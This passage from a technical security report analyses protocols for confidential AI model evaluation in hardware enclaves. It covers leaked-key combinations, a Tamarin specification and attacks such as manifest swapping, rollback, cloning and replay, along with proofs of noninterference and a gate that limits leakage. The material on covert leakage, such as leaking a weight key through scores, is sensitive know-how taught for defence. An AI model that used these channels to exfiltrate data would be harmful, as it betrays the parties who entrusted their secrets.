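Fixing one flaw does not justify removing the rule from the model. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* covers the flaw behind Fabricked, an attack that corrupted SEV-SNP's protections at startup. The Hacker News reports that a later attack, Mior, corrupted them through a separate flaw. An update also cannot make W or T secret again once the attacker has copied them.

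### Thirty-two combinations of leaked keys

An evaluator needs to know which leaks are enough to break each goal. Suppose the channel uses exported authenticators, with the TLS software inside the measured enclave. The host gives the enclave its long-term TLS key at startup, and f signs the contract and r with the session signing key. This signature and the evidence for the key form a receipt that the evaluator can show to others. Five keys matter:

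- **S**, the enclave's session signing key
- **L**, the long-term TLS key that a certificate authority has certified
- **A**, the attestation key of the agreed machine
- **B**, the attestation key of another machine of the same make
- **M**, the manufacturer's certification key

The attacker is an outsider who controls the network but cannot read enclave memory or forge evidence without a key. Each of the five keys has either leaked or not before the run, which gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations. An attacker can ignore a leaked key, so if one set of leaked keys allows an attack, every larger set that contains it does too. We therefore only need to find the minimal sets that allow an attack.

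| Goal | Minimal leaks with the machine pinned | Cases broken | Minimal leaks with any machine accepted | Cases broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W and T stay secret on the way to the enclave | L+A, L+M | 12 | L+A, L+B, L+M | 14 |
| The client reaches the agreed machine | L+A, L+M | 12 | L | 16 |
| The receipt for r is genuine | S, A, M | 28 | S, A, B, M | 30 |

To read W or T, the attacker must pose as the enclave at the other end of the connection. It needs evidence that matches its own connection, which it can forge with A or M, and it needs L to sign the authenticator. S does not help, because the exporter value in the evidence prevents a relay attack. If the client accepts any machine, the attacker can use B instead of A.

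If the client accepts any machine, L alone breaks the second goal, because the attacker can divert the client to a genuine enclave elsewhere. The attacker might then read W there with an attack such as DDRop.

The receipt is the easiest to fake because the person who checks it was not on the original connection, so L has no effect. An attacker with S can sign a false result and attach the enclave's genuine evidence. An attacker with A or M can forge evidence for its own signing key. It would be safer for the chip to sign the contract and r directly. S alone would then not be enough to fake a receipt, and with the machine pinned, the number of broken cases would fall from 28 to 24.

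These counts are not probabilities, and they understate the value of pinning. Pinning reduces the number of cases where secrecy breaks only from 14 to 12, but B represents every other machine of that make, and without pinning, a leak from any one of them is enough to break secrecy.

If the attacker is the host, it already has L, so either A or M alone is enough to break secrecy, even if the client pins the machine. If the client accepts any machine, the host can divert the client without any leaked keys.

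The minimal combinations also give the analyst the exact exception for the secrecy lemma. With the machine pinned, it is:

> RevealL and (RevealA or RevealM), all before SendW

This reasoning still needs a machine check. The analyst would prove the lemma with this exception, then use the tool to search for an attack that uses only L and A and another that uses only L and M. If either attack did not exist, the exception would be too broad.

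### Requiring two manufacturers

The parties could run f on the same W and T in enclaves from two manufacturers, such as Intel and AMD, and accept r only if both enclaves produced valid receipts for it. An attacker could then no longer fake the result with a single leak and would need one of S, A or M for each enclave, which gives nine minimal pairs.

Secrecy gets worse, however, because both enclaves hold W and T. With pinned machines, an outsider has four minimal combinations that break secrecy, up from two, and a host with both long-term keys needs only one of four leaks. Splitting W so that neither enclave holds all of it would avoid this, but the enclaves would then have to run the model on the separate pieces, which is likely to be far too slow for a large model.

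Using machines from two manufacturers also does not guarantee that they fail independently. TEE.fail broke Nvidia's GPU attestation through the virtual machine it relied on. In November 2026, a rival hosting both machines could have forged Intel evidence with DDRop and AMD evidence with Mior, if the AMD machine was vulnerable and lacked the fix. Requiring both manufacturers is therefore most useful when different parties host the two machines and the main concern is a false result.

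## Specifying the whole evaluation protocol

The protocol below extends the running example beyond the attested channel to cover the contract between the two owners, the limit on runs and the result. It is an illustration, not a deployed design, and has no verifier results.

### The manifest

The developer D and the evaluator E begin by signing a manifest, M, which is a fuller version of the contract c.

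| Entry in M | Purpose |
|---|---|
| s, built from one random number from each party | Makes every manifest new |
| D and E | Name the two parties |
| h(f) and img | Fix the scoring program and the enclave image, which loads f only if its hash matches |
| mach | Names the agreed machine |
| w = com(W, k) and t = com(T, l) | Fix the weights and tests without revealing them |
| N | Sets the permitted number of runs |
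| form | Sets what r may contain, such as a single score from 0 to 100 |

The developer encrypts W under keyW, and the evaluator encrypts T under keyT. They give the encrypted files to the host in advance, so only short messages have to pass through the attested channel.

The specification assumes that both parties have approved f and agreed on how to grade answers and who may see r, and that the host does not withhold r.

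### Roles, messages and state

In the listing, `evidence(...)` is the chip's signature on the values in parentheses, together with `img` and `mach`. `bind` is the exporter value and enclave key that tie the evidence to the current connection. A failed `require` ends the session. Square brackets hold the events that the queries refer to.

```
DEVELOPER     state: W, k, keyW, used = 0
  [Approve(D, E, M)]  sign M and send the signature to E
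  require E's signature on M
  connect to the enclave
  require evidence("ready", id, h(M), bind)
  i := used + 1;  require i ≤ N;  used := i
  [Start(D, M, i)]
  [SendW(W, M, i, id)]  send keyW, k, i
  receive r and a receipt
  require receipt = evidence("result", h(M), i, r)
  [Accept(D, E, M, i, r)]

EVALUATOR     state: T, l, keyT, used = 0
  [Approve(E, D, M)]  sign M and send the signature to D
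  require D's signature on M
  connect to the enclave
  require evidence("loaded", id, h(M), i, bind)
  require i = used + 1 and i ≤ N;  used := i
  [Start(E, M, i)]
  [SendT(T, M, i, id)]  send keyT, l
  receive r and a receipt
  require receipt = evidence("result", h(M), i, r)
  [Accept(E, D, M, i, r)]

ENCLAVE       the host supplies M, f and both encrypted files
  choose a random id
  send D evidence("ready", id, h(M), bind)
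  receive keyW, k, i;  decrypt W;  require com(W, k) = w
  send E evidence("loaded", id, h(M), i, bind)
  receive keyT, l;  decrypt T;  require com(T, l) = t
  r := f(W, T);  require that r has the agreed form
  [Run(M, i, id, r)]
  receipt := evidence("result", h(M), i, r)
  erase W, T and all keys
  send r and the receipt to D and E;  stop
```

The developer releases its key first, so the evaluator's evidence describes an enclave that already holds the right weights. Each enclave runs f once and saves nothing to disk. For a second run, the host must start a new enclave and both parties must release their keys again, so each party can enforce N by counting its own releases.

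The chip signs the receipt directly, so a stolen session signing key is not enough to forge a receipt. The tags "ready", "loaded" and "result" prevent anyone from passing off one kind of evidence as another.

In a symbolic model, f is a function symbol with no equations. Anyone who knows W and T can compute f(W, T), but nobody can work backward from r. Whether the real program lets r reveal more than it should needs a separate proof. In Tamarin, the enclave's last step could look like this:

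```
functions: f/2, com/2

rule Enclave_run:
  let r       = f(W, T)
      receipt = sign(<'result', 'img', 'mach', h(M), i, r>, ~ak)
  in
  [ Loaded(id, M, t, i, W), FromEvaluator(id, T, l), !AttKey(~ak) ]
  --[ Eq(com(T, l), t), Run(M, i, id, r) ]->
  [ Out(<r, receipt>) ]
```

`Loaded` is a linear fact, which represents both the erasure of W and the rule that each enclave runs once.

### The queries

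Seven of the ten queries restate the evaluation goals with the new events. The "same manifest" and "same enclave" queries are correlation properties, and the last query checks that an honest run can finish.

| Query | Formula |
|---|---|
| Secrecy of W | SendW(W, M, i, id) ⇒ the attacker never learns W |
| Secrecy of T | SendT(T, M, i, id) ⇒ the attacker never learns T |
| Correct result | Accept(p, q, M, i, r) ⇒ for some W, k, T, l: w = com(W, k), t = com(T, l) and r = f(W, T) |
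| Agreement | Accept(p, q, M, i, r) ⇒ Approve(q, p, M) |
| Freshness | Accept(p, q, M, i, r) ⇒ Start(p, M, i), then Run(M, i, id, r), both before Accept |
| Run limit | Approve(p, q, M), Run(M, i, id, r) and Run(M, i, id′, r′) ⇒ both are the same run, and i ≤ N |
| Nothing beyond r | Two versions with different secrets but equal results look the same |
| Same manifest | SendW(W, M, i, id) and Run(M′, j, id, r) ⇒ M = M′; likewise for SendT |
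| Same enclave | SendW(W, M, i, id) and SendT(T, M, i, id′) ⇒ id = id′ |
| Reachability | In some run, D and E both accept the same r |

The run limit includes Approve because it has to hold only for manifests that an honest party has signed. An attacker can always write its own manifest, supply its own weights and tests, and run those as often as it likes. To allow for stolen keys, the analyst would add the exceptions for leaks to each formula.

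### Four checks and what happens without them

Each of the following four attacks works if one safeguard is removed. None gives the attacker all of W or T, so an analyst who wrote only the two secrecy queries would miss them.

**Evidence for a different test set.** Suppose the "ready" evidence leaves out h(M). The developer has agreed to a test of 500 biology questions that returns one score. A dishonest evaluator who controls the host can then do the following:

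1. It writes a second manifest, M′, with the same w but a commitment to other tests, T′. The form in M′ allows full transcripts.
2. It starts the genuine enclave image with M′.
3. The developer finds the right image, machine and connection, and releases keyW.
4. The enclave checks W and T′ against the commitments in M′. Both match, so it runs the model on T′ and returns every answer.

The developer would reject the receipt, because it contains h(M′), but by then the evaluator has the transcripts. The "same manifest" query catches this.

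BI-SGX, an open-source system for analyzing confidential data such as patient records, had a similar flaw. A researcher requests a record by its number, and the enclave fetches it from a database that the host controls. *Towards Formal Verification of State Continuity for Enclave Programs* (Jangid, Chen and colleagues, 2021) used Tamarin to show that the host could return a different record. The encryption authenticated each record but did not tie it to its number. In the illustration, the commitments w and t prevent the host from swapping the encrypted files in this way.

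To let long evaluations survive a crash, a designer might have the enclave save its keys and the run number in an encrypted file, and have the parties stop counting runs. The host can then roll back the run counter by copying the file before the first run and restoring the copy afterward. The enclave treats the next run as its first, and the parties see nothing unusual.

This matters most if the model samples its answers at random and M does not fix the seed. If a model has a 10% chance of passing each run, it has an 88% chance of passing at least once in 20. A developer who is also the host could keep running the test and deliver only a passing result. The run-limit query detects this because the trace has two runs with the same M and i.

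The usual defense is a monotonic counter, which can only go up. The enclave increases the counter each time it saves its state, stores the new value in the file, and checks after a restart that the file's value matches the counter. *Recalling a Witness* (2017) gives a machine-checked proof of Ariadne, a recovery protocol that uses one such hardware counter. But Briongos, Karame and colleagues report in *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (2026) that hardware counters are not available to SGX enclaves in the cloud.

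Even with a counter, the order of steps matters. Hyperledger Sawtooth, a blockchain framework, used a counter to limit each machine to one certificate per round. Jangid and colleagues found that two enclaves running in parallel could both read the counter before either increased it, so the machine got two certificates. The developers fixed this by increasing the counter first. For the same reason, the parties in the illustration update `used` before they send their keys.

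The host cannot change their counts, but a genuine crash after a key is released uses up a run. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) describes the same problem with hardware counters, where an enclave cannot tell a badly timed crash from an attack. The parties could set N to 3 to allow for crashes, but a dishonest host could use the spare runs to raise the chance of a pass from 10% to 27% in this example. However, the receipt includes i, so an evaluator who gets a receipt for run 3 knows to ask about the first two.

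**Two enclave instances.** If the enclave accepts the keys in either order and the evaluator accepts "ready" evidence as well as "loaded", the host can connect the two parties to different enclaves with the same M, as in the earlier two-client attack. The "same enclave" query then fails as soon as both parties have released their keys.

The commitment checks keep the immediate harm small, but the host can now keep W and T in two idle enclaves indefinitely, giving it time to attack the hardware.

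The harm would be greater if the enclaves also saved their keys to disk. On SGX, enclaves that run the same program on the same machine can derive the same storage key, and Briongos and colleagues note that the hardware cannot tell them apart. Each enclave could read the key the other had saved, and both could then carry out run 1. If the model's outputs were sampled, the host could even give the two parties different scores.

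Briongos and colleagues examined 72 SGX applications and found 14 vulnerable to such cloning attacks, including three that already used monotonic counters against rollback. They assessed the applications mainly from design documents rather than by testing the software.

**An old result for a newer model.** Suppose the receipt covers only r. An older model scored 92 on a safety test, and the parties have signed a new manifest for its successor, which scores lower. The developer, who is also the host, discards the new receipt and sends the old one. The old receipt has a genuine signature from the right machine and image, so the evaluator accepts 92 as the new model's score. The freshness query catches this because no run under the new manifest produced that r.

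### The nearest verified protocols

A search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no machine-checked proof of a complete two-party evaluation protocol, though it could have missed unpublished industrial work. The closest published proofs all cover a simpler problem.

Hacher comes closest to verifying the computation itself. It is a system for serverless computing, in which a cloud runs small functions on request. Sabanic, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential Serverless Computing*, introduce what they call differential attestation. The system reuses its measurements of software that has not changed and measures only the input and output of each call, which keeps attestation fast enough for functions that run for milliseconds. Their Tamarin model also treats the program as a function symbol, and they proved this property:

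> UsrTrustRes(tm, zy, tr, in, res) ⇒ compute(tm, zy, tr, in) = res

If a user trusts the result *res*, then *res* is what the approved software (tm, zy and tr) produces from the input *in*. This property is close to the "correct result" query, but it does not require that a run took place, so it cannot express freshness or a limit on runs.

Hacher also assumes that users trust whoever supplies the function. The supplier holds a private key that decrypts users' requests, and when Sabanic and colleagues removed the supplier from the list of parties with access, the secrecy property failed in Tamarin. If the developer were the supplier in a confidential evaluation, it could read T. Anyone who later stole the key could also decrypt old requests, a problem the researchers leave for future work.

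*LURK-T* proposes keeping a TLS server's private key on a separate machine. Its main result, proved with ProVerif, is that whenever a client finishes a handshake, the part of the server that handles connections and the enclave that holds the key have both taken part in the expected order with the same data, unless a key has leaked or the cryptography is weak. An evaluation also has three participants whose records must match, so the ProVerif query for this agreement is a useful template. But LURK-T protects one server's key and does not compute on two owners' secrets. Its model also assumes that the enclave is sound and that the enclave's link to the rest of the server is private, whereas an evaluation has to establish both through attestation.

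A key broker checks an enclave's evidence and then releases a secret to it. Each party does the same here when it sends its key. In *Security analysis of attested TLS and attested EDHOC*, Sardar says he leads a project to formally verify a key-broker service for the Confidential Computing Consortium. The 2026 talk description gives no results from that project. A proof would help with the release of keyW and keyT, but probably not with the manifest, the run limit or the receipt.

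*Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025) may contain the closest verified machine-learning protocol. Federated learning trains a shared model on data from many devices without collecting the raw data. The paper uses Tamarin to model an attested enclave that plans the training and clients that audit it. The protocol protects people who contribute data, so it has no secret test set or agreed score.

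### Attestable Audits

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) describes the design closest to the illustration, but the design has no formal proof. An enclave receives an encrypted model from its developer and encrypted tests from an auditor, runs the audit in a sandbox, and publishes the result with an attestation. Users can later check that the model answering them is the one that passed. The prototype ran a compressed version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. It had to use CPUs, which cost 21.7 times as much as using a GPU.

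The auditor's code is also secret from the developer, who relies on the sandbox and on an agreement between the auditor and a regulator. In the illustration, the developer reads f before approving it.

Schnabl and colleagues set six security goals and argue for them in prose. None of the goals limits the number of runs, and the listings leave out protection against replay. The printed pseudocode also has three slips that the queries above would expose:

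- The final attestation covers hashes of the model and the audit but not the result, R. Anyone could attach a different R to it, which violates the "correct result" query.
- The enclave derives the auditor's key from the developer's message, so it could not decrypt the auditor's tests. The reachability query would fail.
- In an optional earlier step, the enclave compresses the model and encrypts it under a value that has already crossed the network in the open. An eavesdropper could decrypt the model, which violates the secrecy of W.

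These are probably typing errors. The text correctly says that the attestation binds R and that the compressed model stays encrypted under the shared key, and the prototype evidently ran.

### How much work a proof would take

The illustration would need about 20 Tamarin rules, including a few for stolen keys, if the model assumes that the attested channel is secure. That is less than half the size of the SEV-SNP model. Fixing N at a small number such as 2 would avoid a general counter, which tends to make proofs harder. Jangid and colleagues needed two to five helper lemmas for each of their three programs, so the whole evaluation might need ten or more.

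| Comparable model | Size | Reported effort |
|---|---|---|
| SEV-SNP, Tamarin | 43 rules, 114 properties | About 6 hours for the final run |
| LURK-T, ProVerif | 29 queries, 24 of them inherited from an existing TLS model | 17.25 hours on a laptop, of which the three-party query took 1.5 hours |
| WPA2, Tamarin | 85 lemmas | 12 person-months |

On this basis, an experienced analyst might need one to three months to write the model and prove the trace properties. This is a rough guess, because only the WPA2 figure measures human work. A model that included the full attested TLS handshake could take a year or more, and Tamarin might never finish it. The same is true of the equivalence query for "nothing beyond r", even in the small model.

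Assuming a secure channel saves most of the work, and other researchers have also done this. In *PRA-TLS*, Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) verified a protocol that attests the ordinary application calling an enclave. They replaced the TLS handshake with a secure channel and left out the enclave's own attestation, citing earlier analyses of both. However, their protocol extends RA-TLS, in which earlier work using ProVerif had found flaws. An analyst who assumes a secure channel should therefore choose one that has its own security proof. The proof for the channel recommended here, exported authenticators with attestation, was still unfinished in March 2026.

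## Proving that the enclave program releases only the agreed result

The Tamarin rule for the enclave's last step outputs only r and the receipt, so f cannot leak W in that model. The real f is a large program that might write test questions to a log file or copy too many bytes into a network message, and the protocol proof would succeed even if it did.

*Moat* (Sinha, Rajamani and colleagues, 2015) describes a bug of this kind. An enclave encrypts a secret and copies the ciphertext to ordinary memory so that the host can save it to disk. The host controls the variable that sets how many bytes are copied. If the host raises that number, the enclave also copies whatever lies next to the ciphertext, including the encryption key. A protocol model would omit this bug because it would represent the whole step as "output the encrypted secret", which is safe.

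### Comparing two runs

The standard definition of a program that leaks nothing is noninterference. It compares two runs in which the attacker does exactly the same things and only the secrets differ. If the attacker's view is always the same in both, the program reveals nothing about the secrets:

> for all secrets s₀, s₁ and attacker actions a: view(s₀, a) = view(s₁, a)

An evaluation cannot satisfy this, because r depends on W and T. The relaxed form compares only runs that should give the same result:

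> if f(s₀) = f(s₁), then view(s₀, a) = view(s₁, a)

Here f is the agreed scoring function, and the view comes from the program meant to compute it. This applies the "nothing beyond r" goal to the code. If the attacker is the developer, who already knows W, both runs use the same W and only T differs.

The analyst decides what the view contains. It might include only the content of messages, or also their length and timing. Suppose T holds 1,000 questions of equal length, and `run` always generates 200 tokens in the same amount of time. This program then satisfies the relaxed form even with length and timing in the view:

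```
correct := 0
for each (question, key) in T:
  answer  := run(W, question)
  correct := correct + same(answer, key)   # adds 1 or 0, in equal time
send correct
```

The next version also gives the evaluator an encrypted explanation of each wrong answer:

```
correct := 0;  notes := ""
for each (question, key) in T:
  answer := run(W, question)
  if answer = key:  correct := correct + 1
  else:             notes := notes + run(W, "Explain: " + answer)
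send correct
send encrypt(keyE, notes)                  # only the evaluator has keyE
```

This program leaks information in two ways. Encryption does not hide length, and texts of 200 tokens vary in length, so two test sets with the same score can produce ciphertexts of different sizes. The program also takes about twice as long on each question the model gets wrong, so a developer who is also the host could time the work and learn which questions those were. A proof would miss both leaks if the view contained only message contents and treated ciphertexts as opaque.

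Most program verifiers analyze one run at a time, so they cannot check noninterference directly. One solution is self-composition, which combines two copies of the program so that the verifier can prove their outputs match. Another is a type system that labels data as secret or public and rejects any program in which secret data could flow into public data.

### Proofs about the enclave's own code

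Moat uses the second method on machine code, the instructions that the processor executes, so its users do not have to trust a compiler. It labels every register and memory location and updates the labels at each instruction. It also catches indirect leaks. For example, if a program writes a 1 to outside memory only when a secret equals 42, an observer who sees the 1 learns the secret.

The attacker in Moat can overwrite all memory outside the enclave between any two instructions. Sinha and colleagues proved that this simple attacker is as powerful as one that also manipulates page tables and triggers interrupts. They verified four programs of 147 to 575 instructions, each in under a minute. When a check fails, Moat returns an example run that shows the leak.

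An analyst can also split a proof between Moat and ProVerif. In the password example, once the researchers had fixed the copying bug, Moat proved that the enclave never leaks its storage key. With this as an assumption, ProVerif proved that the encrypted message was safe to send. The analyst could then mark the message as an approved output in Moat. A confidential evaluation needs the same link between the proof about the channel and the proof about f.

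However, Moat does not check what the program writes to an approved output. A program that wrote W instead of r would pass, so the analyst needs a separate argument that the output is the agreed score. The formula with f closes this gap by specifying which value the program may reveal. *Automatic Enforcement of Expressive Security Policies using Enclaves* (Gollamudi and Chong, 2016) supports such policies, called delimited release, as well as policies that require a program to erase data. Both suit an evaluation, in which the enclave should release r and then erase W and T.

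Gollamudi and Chong prove, for a small model language, that their type system enforces these policies even if the attacker corrupts all the code outside the enclave and, in some circumstances, code inside it. *Language Support for Secure Software Development with Enclaves* (2021) brings similar checks to Java, but an inference stack typically mixes Python, C++ and GPU code.

### Proofs about the layer underneath

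Even a correct program depends on the platform to protect it from the host. *A Formal Foundation for Secure Remote Execution of Enclaves* (Subramanyan, Sinha and colleagues, 2017) defines an idealized enclave platform, the trusted abstract platform, and uses self-composition to prove that it protects a program's integrity and confidentiality and measures the program correctly. The paper then shows that models of Intel's SGX and MIT's Sanctum processor behave like the ideal platform, although SGX matches only a weaker version in which the attacker also learns something from caches and page tables.

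Subramanyan and colleagues warn that adding an operation to a secure platform can make it insecure, so each extension needs its own proof. *Cerberus* (2022) provides a proof for an extension that lets enclaves share read-only memory.

Komodo replaces much of SGX's enclave-management hardware with a monitor, a small program that runs on an Arm chip. Ferraiuolo, Baumann and colleagues (2017) proved a relaxed form of noninterference for the monitor's actual code. Four axioms list what an enclave may reveal to the operating system, such as its return value and the type of interrupt that stopped it. The work took about two person-years.

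*Design and Verification of the Arm Confidential Compute Architecture* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) verifies an early prototype of Arm's CCA firmware. Ordinary noninterference fails because the hypervisor may take back an enclave's memory without permission, which affects the enclave's private data. The proof instead compares the firmware with an ideal system in which every enclave has its own memory and registers, and six rules specify when data may leave them. To understand what the proof guarantees, a reader has to trust only the roughly 200 lines that describe this ideal system.

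The proof also exposed a serious bug. The firmware did not clear some registers before returning control to the hypervisor, so an enclave's data could have leaked through them. Arm's developers confirmed the findings and used them to improve the firmware.

Amazon has since put a verified isolation layer into production. In *Nitro Isolation Engine*, Mulligan (2025) announced a small Rust program that separates virtual machines on Amazon's Graviton5 servers, with 260,000 lines of machine-checked models and proofs. In a 2026 conference talk, Chong, Dockins and colleagues put the total at about 330,000 lines. They prove that an observer cannot distinguish two states of a virtual machine except through permitted releases. Saidi writes in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that the proof covers starting, running and shutting down a virtual machine, and that Amazon plans to let third parties inspect the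 code and proofs. The proof does not yet cover the management of PCI devices, which normally include a server's GPUs.

| System | What the researchers verified | Size | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moat | Four enclave programs | 147–575 instructions each | Side channels, cryptographic library, multiple threads |
| Trusted abstract platform | Models of SGX and Sanctum | 4,800 lines of models, 4,300 of proof | The chips themselves, multiple cores, attacks on memory chips |
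| Komodo | Code of the monitor | 2,710 lines of code, 18,655 of proof | Multiple cores, most side channels |
| Arm CCA | Code of prototype firmware | About 3,700 lines of code, 20,600 of models and proof | Side channels, cryptographic library, physical attacks |
| Nitro Isolation Engine | Code of a production isolation layer | About 330,000 lines of models and proof | PCI devices, Rust compiler, hardware |

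All the systems in the table except Moat protect an enclave's data from outsiders but do not prevent the enclave's own code from leaking it. Li and colleagues explicitly assume that a virtual machine does not reveal its own data, on purpose or by accident. These proofs therefore give an evaluator no assurance that a bug in f won't leak data.

### Timing and speculative execution

To cover timing, the analyst extends the attacker's view to include the sequence of branches the program takes and memory addresses it uses, along with the inputs to any variable-speed instructions. A program is constant-time if none of these depends on secrets, which is noninterference for the extended view.

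A compiler can break constant-time behavior by turning branch-free source code into machine code with a branch. Barthe, Blazy and colleagues addressed this in 2020 with a C compiler that provably preserves constant-time behavior. *Formalization of security* (2026) cites this work. Komodo includes a hash function proven not to leak through cache use or timing. Its monitor also blocks a known attack on SGX, in which the operating system triggers page faults to learn which memory an enclave is using.

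Speculative execution requires a stronger property than constant-time behavior. A processor often guesses which way a branch will go and runs ahead. If the guess is wrong, it discards the results, but they may leave traces in the cache. A constant-time program can still leak if the processor speculatively skips a bounds check and reads a secret that the program would never read in a normal run. The proof therefore has to cover what an attacker can observe on these wrongly guessed paths. A compiler that preserves ordinary constant-time behavior does not necessarily preserve this stronger property, which researchers have proved mostly for short cryptographic routines.

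Some of a language model's computation suits constant-time execution, since a matrix multiplication usually performs the same operations whatever the numbers are. But models normally stop when an answer is complete, so the running time reveals the answer's length. In a mixture-of-experts model, which uses different parts of the network for different inputs, memory access also depends on the question. To remove these differences, the model would always have to do the maximum amount of work, which could greatly increase the computation an evaluation needs.

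### The size of an inference stack

None of these proofs covers a GPU, its driver or an inference library. The Linux kernel alone has tens of millions of lines of source code, although an enclave image would use only part of it. The Komodo and Arm projects needed roughly five to seven lines of models and proof for each line of code. At that rate, one million lines of inference code would need roughly five to seven million lines of models and proof. At Komodo's pace, the work would take more than 700 person-years.

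The labor estimate is probably too high today, because AI systems can write many machine-checked proofs. But people would still have to agree on what each layer should do, and outsiders cannot verify closed GPU firmware. The proof would also need a formal description of the GPU's instructions and of thousands of threads running at once. Moat and the trusted abstract platform both model only a single thread.

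### Confining the code that nobody can verify

The alternative is to treat the inference stack as hostile and prove only that it cannot send anything out except through a small trusted component. Sinha, Costa and colleagues (2016) developed this approach in *A Design and Verification Methodology for Secure Isolated Regions* after finding that Moat did not scale beyond a few hundred instructions. They divide the enclave's code into an application and a small library. The application may contain exploitable bugs or even malicious third-party code. Only the library can write outside the enclave, and it encrypts everything it sends.

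Their method has three steps:

1. A compiler adds checks to the application. Before a write through a pointer, for example, the program checks that the address is inside the enclave and in memory it is allowed to change.
2. A verifier examines the finished machine code and proves that these checks are sufficient. The application must not write outside the enclave, read the library's keys or enter the library except at its official entry points.
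3. People verify the library once, and many applications can use it.

The verifier treats all the application's data as secret, so it does not have to trace where W or T goes. It can also examine one procedure at a time, which lets it handle much larger programs. Sinha and colleagues tested it on six programs of 14 to 155 kilobytes. The verifier proved 23,997 assertions, timed out on 45, and raised four false alarms. The researchers left the proof of the library for future work.

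Their method protects data from the host and trusts whoever receives the encrypted messages. In an evaluation, the recipients are rivals, and the application could send W to the evaluator through a perfectly encrypted channel. The trusted component therefore also has to restrict what the messages contain. A simple version, here called the gate, could work like this:

```
gate:                           # runs once
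  wait until the agreed time
  x := the value proposed by the inference code
  if x is not a whole number from 0 to 1000:  x := 0
  send x and the receipt
```

The gate always sends one message of a fixed size at a fixed time, even if the inference code has crashed. Since x has only 1,001 possible values, the message can reveal only a limited amount, whatever the inference code does. To get this guarantee, the parties have to prove only that the gate and the barrier around the inference code are correct, rather than prove anything about a million lines of code. The barrier could be a privilege level, a second virtual machine or compiler checks.

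This does not prove that x holds the correct score. The gate would accept 1,000 from a program that never ran the model. The measurement shows that the agreed code is running, but the parties still have to review and test its scoring. Hostile inference code could also put something else into x, such as part of a test question.

The third gap is that information can leak through channels other than messages. The host can observe power use and the volume of encrypted traffic between the CPU and the GPU, and malicious code could vary that traffic to send a signal. At one bit per second, a one-hour run would leak 3,600 bits, far more than the score can carry. Sinha and colleagues exclude such channels from their method. A hardware attack that reads the enclave's memory would also bypass the gate.

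### How much a result can carry

A message with M possible values carries at most log₂(M) bits. For a score on 1,000 items, this is log₂(1001), or about 10 bits. If the enclave instead reports whether the model passed each item, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible results, and the limit is 1,000 bits. In the following table, a full transcript has 500 tokens per answer, from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens:

| Result for 1,000 items | Maximum leak in one run | Maximum leak in 20 runs |
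|---|---|---|
| One overall pass or fail | 1 bit | 20 bits |
| Score from 0 to 1,000 | 10 bits | 199 bits |
| Pass or fail for each item | 1,000 bits | 20,000 bits |
| Full transcripts | 8.3 million bits | 166 million bits |

These are upper limits for hostile code. An honest, deterministic program that repeats the same test gives the same score each time, which reveals nothing new. But hostile code can use the run number to choose which part of a secret to leak next, so the per-run limits add up. The run limit N in the manifest therefore also limits the total leak.

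A model with 8 billion parameters at 16 bits each takes up 128 billion bits, so copying it through ten-bit scores would take almost 13 billion runs. But if keyW has 256 bits, hostile inference code could leak it in 26 scores. In the illustrated protocol, the host already holds W in encrypted form, so an evaluator who was also the host could then decrypt all the weights. If the program released a result for each item, one run would be enough to leak the key.

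The parties can prevent this by keeping keyW away from the inference code. A small trusted loader could decrypt W and erase the key before that code starts. Setting N to 3 would also help, since three scores reveal at most 30 of the key's 256 bits.

Noninterference cannot detect this problem because it takes the permitted release as given. If the parties had approved a scoring function that returned ten bits of keyW, or even all of W, a program that computed it exactly would satisfy the relaxed property. The proof shows that the program releases nothing beyond r, but the parties still have to judge whether r is safe to release.

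Even a correct score can help the developer confirm a guess about T. Suppose the developer has what may be a stolen copy of T. It runs W on the copy and gets 873 out of 1,000, and the official result is also 873. If the model's answers to different questions are independent, another test set of equal difficulty would give exactly 873 only about 4% of the time. The match is therefore good evidence that the copy is genuine, although the enclave released only 10 bits and none of the questions.

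The parties could round the score to the nearest 5%, which leaves 21 possible values, or about 4.4 bits. A match would then be weak evidence, because many other test sets would give the same rounded score. But the evaluator could no longer distinguish models whose scores differ by one or two percentage points.

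## Judging what a symbolic proof guarantees

An evaluator deciding whether to send T may receive a security report containing the words "verified in ProVerif". Those words mean that no run of a specific model violates the specific formulas that were checked. The model leaves out much of the real system, and T could leak through anything it omits. Most of these omissions have already caused problems in some real protocol.

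### Perfect cryptography

In a basic symbolic model, nobody can read an encrypted message without the key. Many real ciphers offer this protection only if the software uses a new counter value for every message. Attackers could make the Wi-Fi protocol WPA2 repeat its counter values, although researchers had judged its handshake secure.

Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11’s WPA2*, trace that judgment to proof sketches from 2005. A separate proof covered the encryption, according to Vanhoef (2017), in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, the slides for a talk. The paper of the same name, by Vanhoef and Piessens, nevertheless broke WPA2 without guessing the password. The attack, known as KRACK, works like this:

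1. The access point sends the third of four handshake messages. The client installs the session key, sets its counter to 0 and replies.
2. The attacker blocks the reply. The client starts to send encrypted data.
3. The access point assumes that its message got lost and sends it again.
4. The client installs the same key a second time, which resets the counter to 0.
5. The client encrypts new data with counter values it has already used, and the attacker can decrypt it.

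KRACK contradicts neither proof. The handshake proof showed that the key stays secret, and the attacker never learns it. The encryption proof assumed that counters never repeat. Neither proof covered the step in between, where the client installs the key.

A symbolic model can catch KRACK if the analyst adds the cipher's weakness as a rule, for example:

> from enc(k, n, m₁) and enc(k, n, m₂), with m₁ ≠ m₂, the attacker learns m₁ and m₂

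Cremers and colleagues modeled WPA2 in Tamarin, including retransmission, sleep mode and the encryption of data, and let the attacker exploit repeated counters. The unpatched model allowed the KRACK attacks. With certain patches, Tamarin proved that the keys stay secret and the handshake authenticates both sides. WPA2 needed such a proof because Vanhoef and Piessens had already found ways around both their own first countermeasure and the one in the official standard.

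The SEV-SNP analysis instead addressed the same danger by proving that honest participants never reuse a counter. A model of any protocol with counter-based encryption should use one of these two approaches.

### An attacker limited to listed operations

A symbolic attacker can interfere only with what the model contains, so a proof can miss attacks that involve anything the model leaves out. One example is FIDO UAF, a standard for logging in with a device such as a phone instead of a password. The server sends a challenge, the device signs it, and an optional value ties the challenge to the TLS connection.

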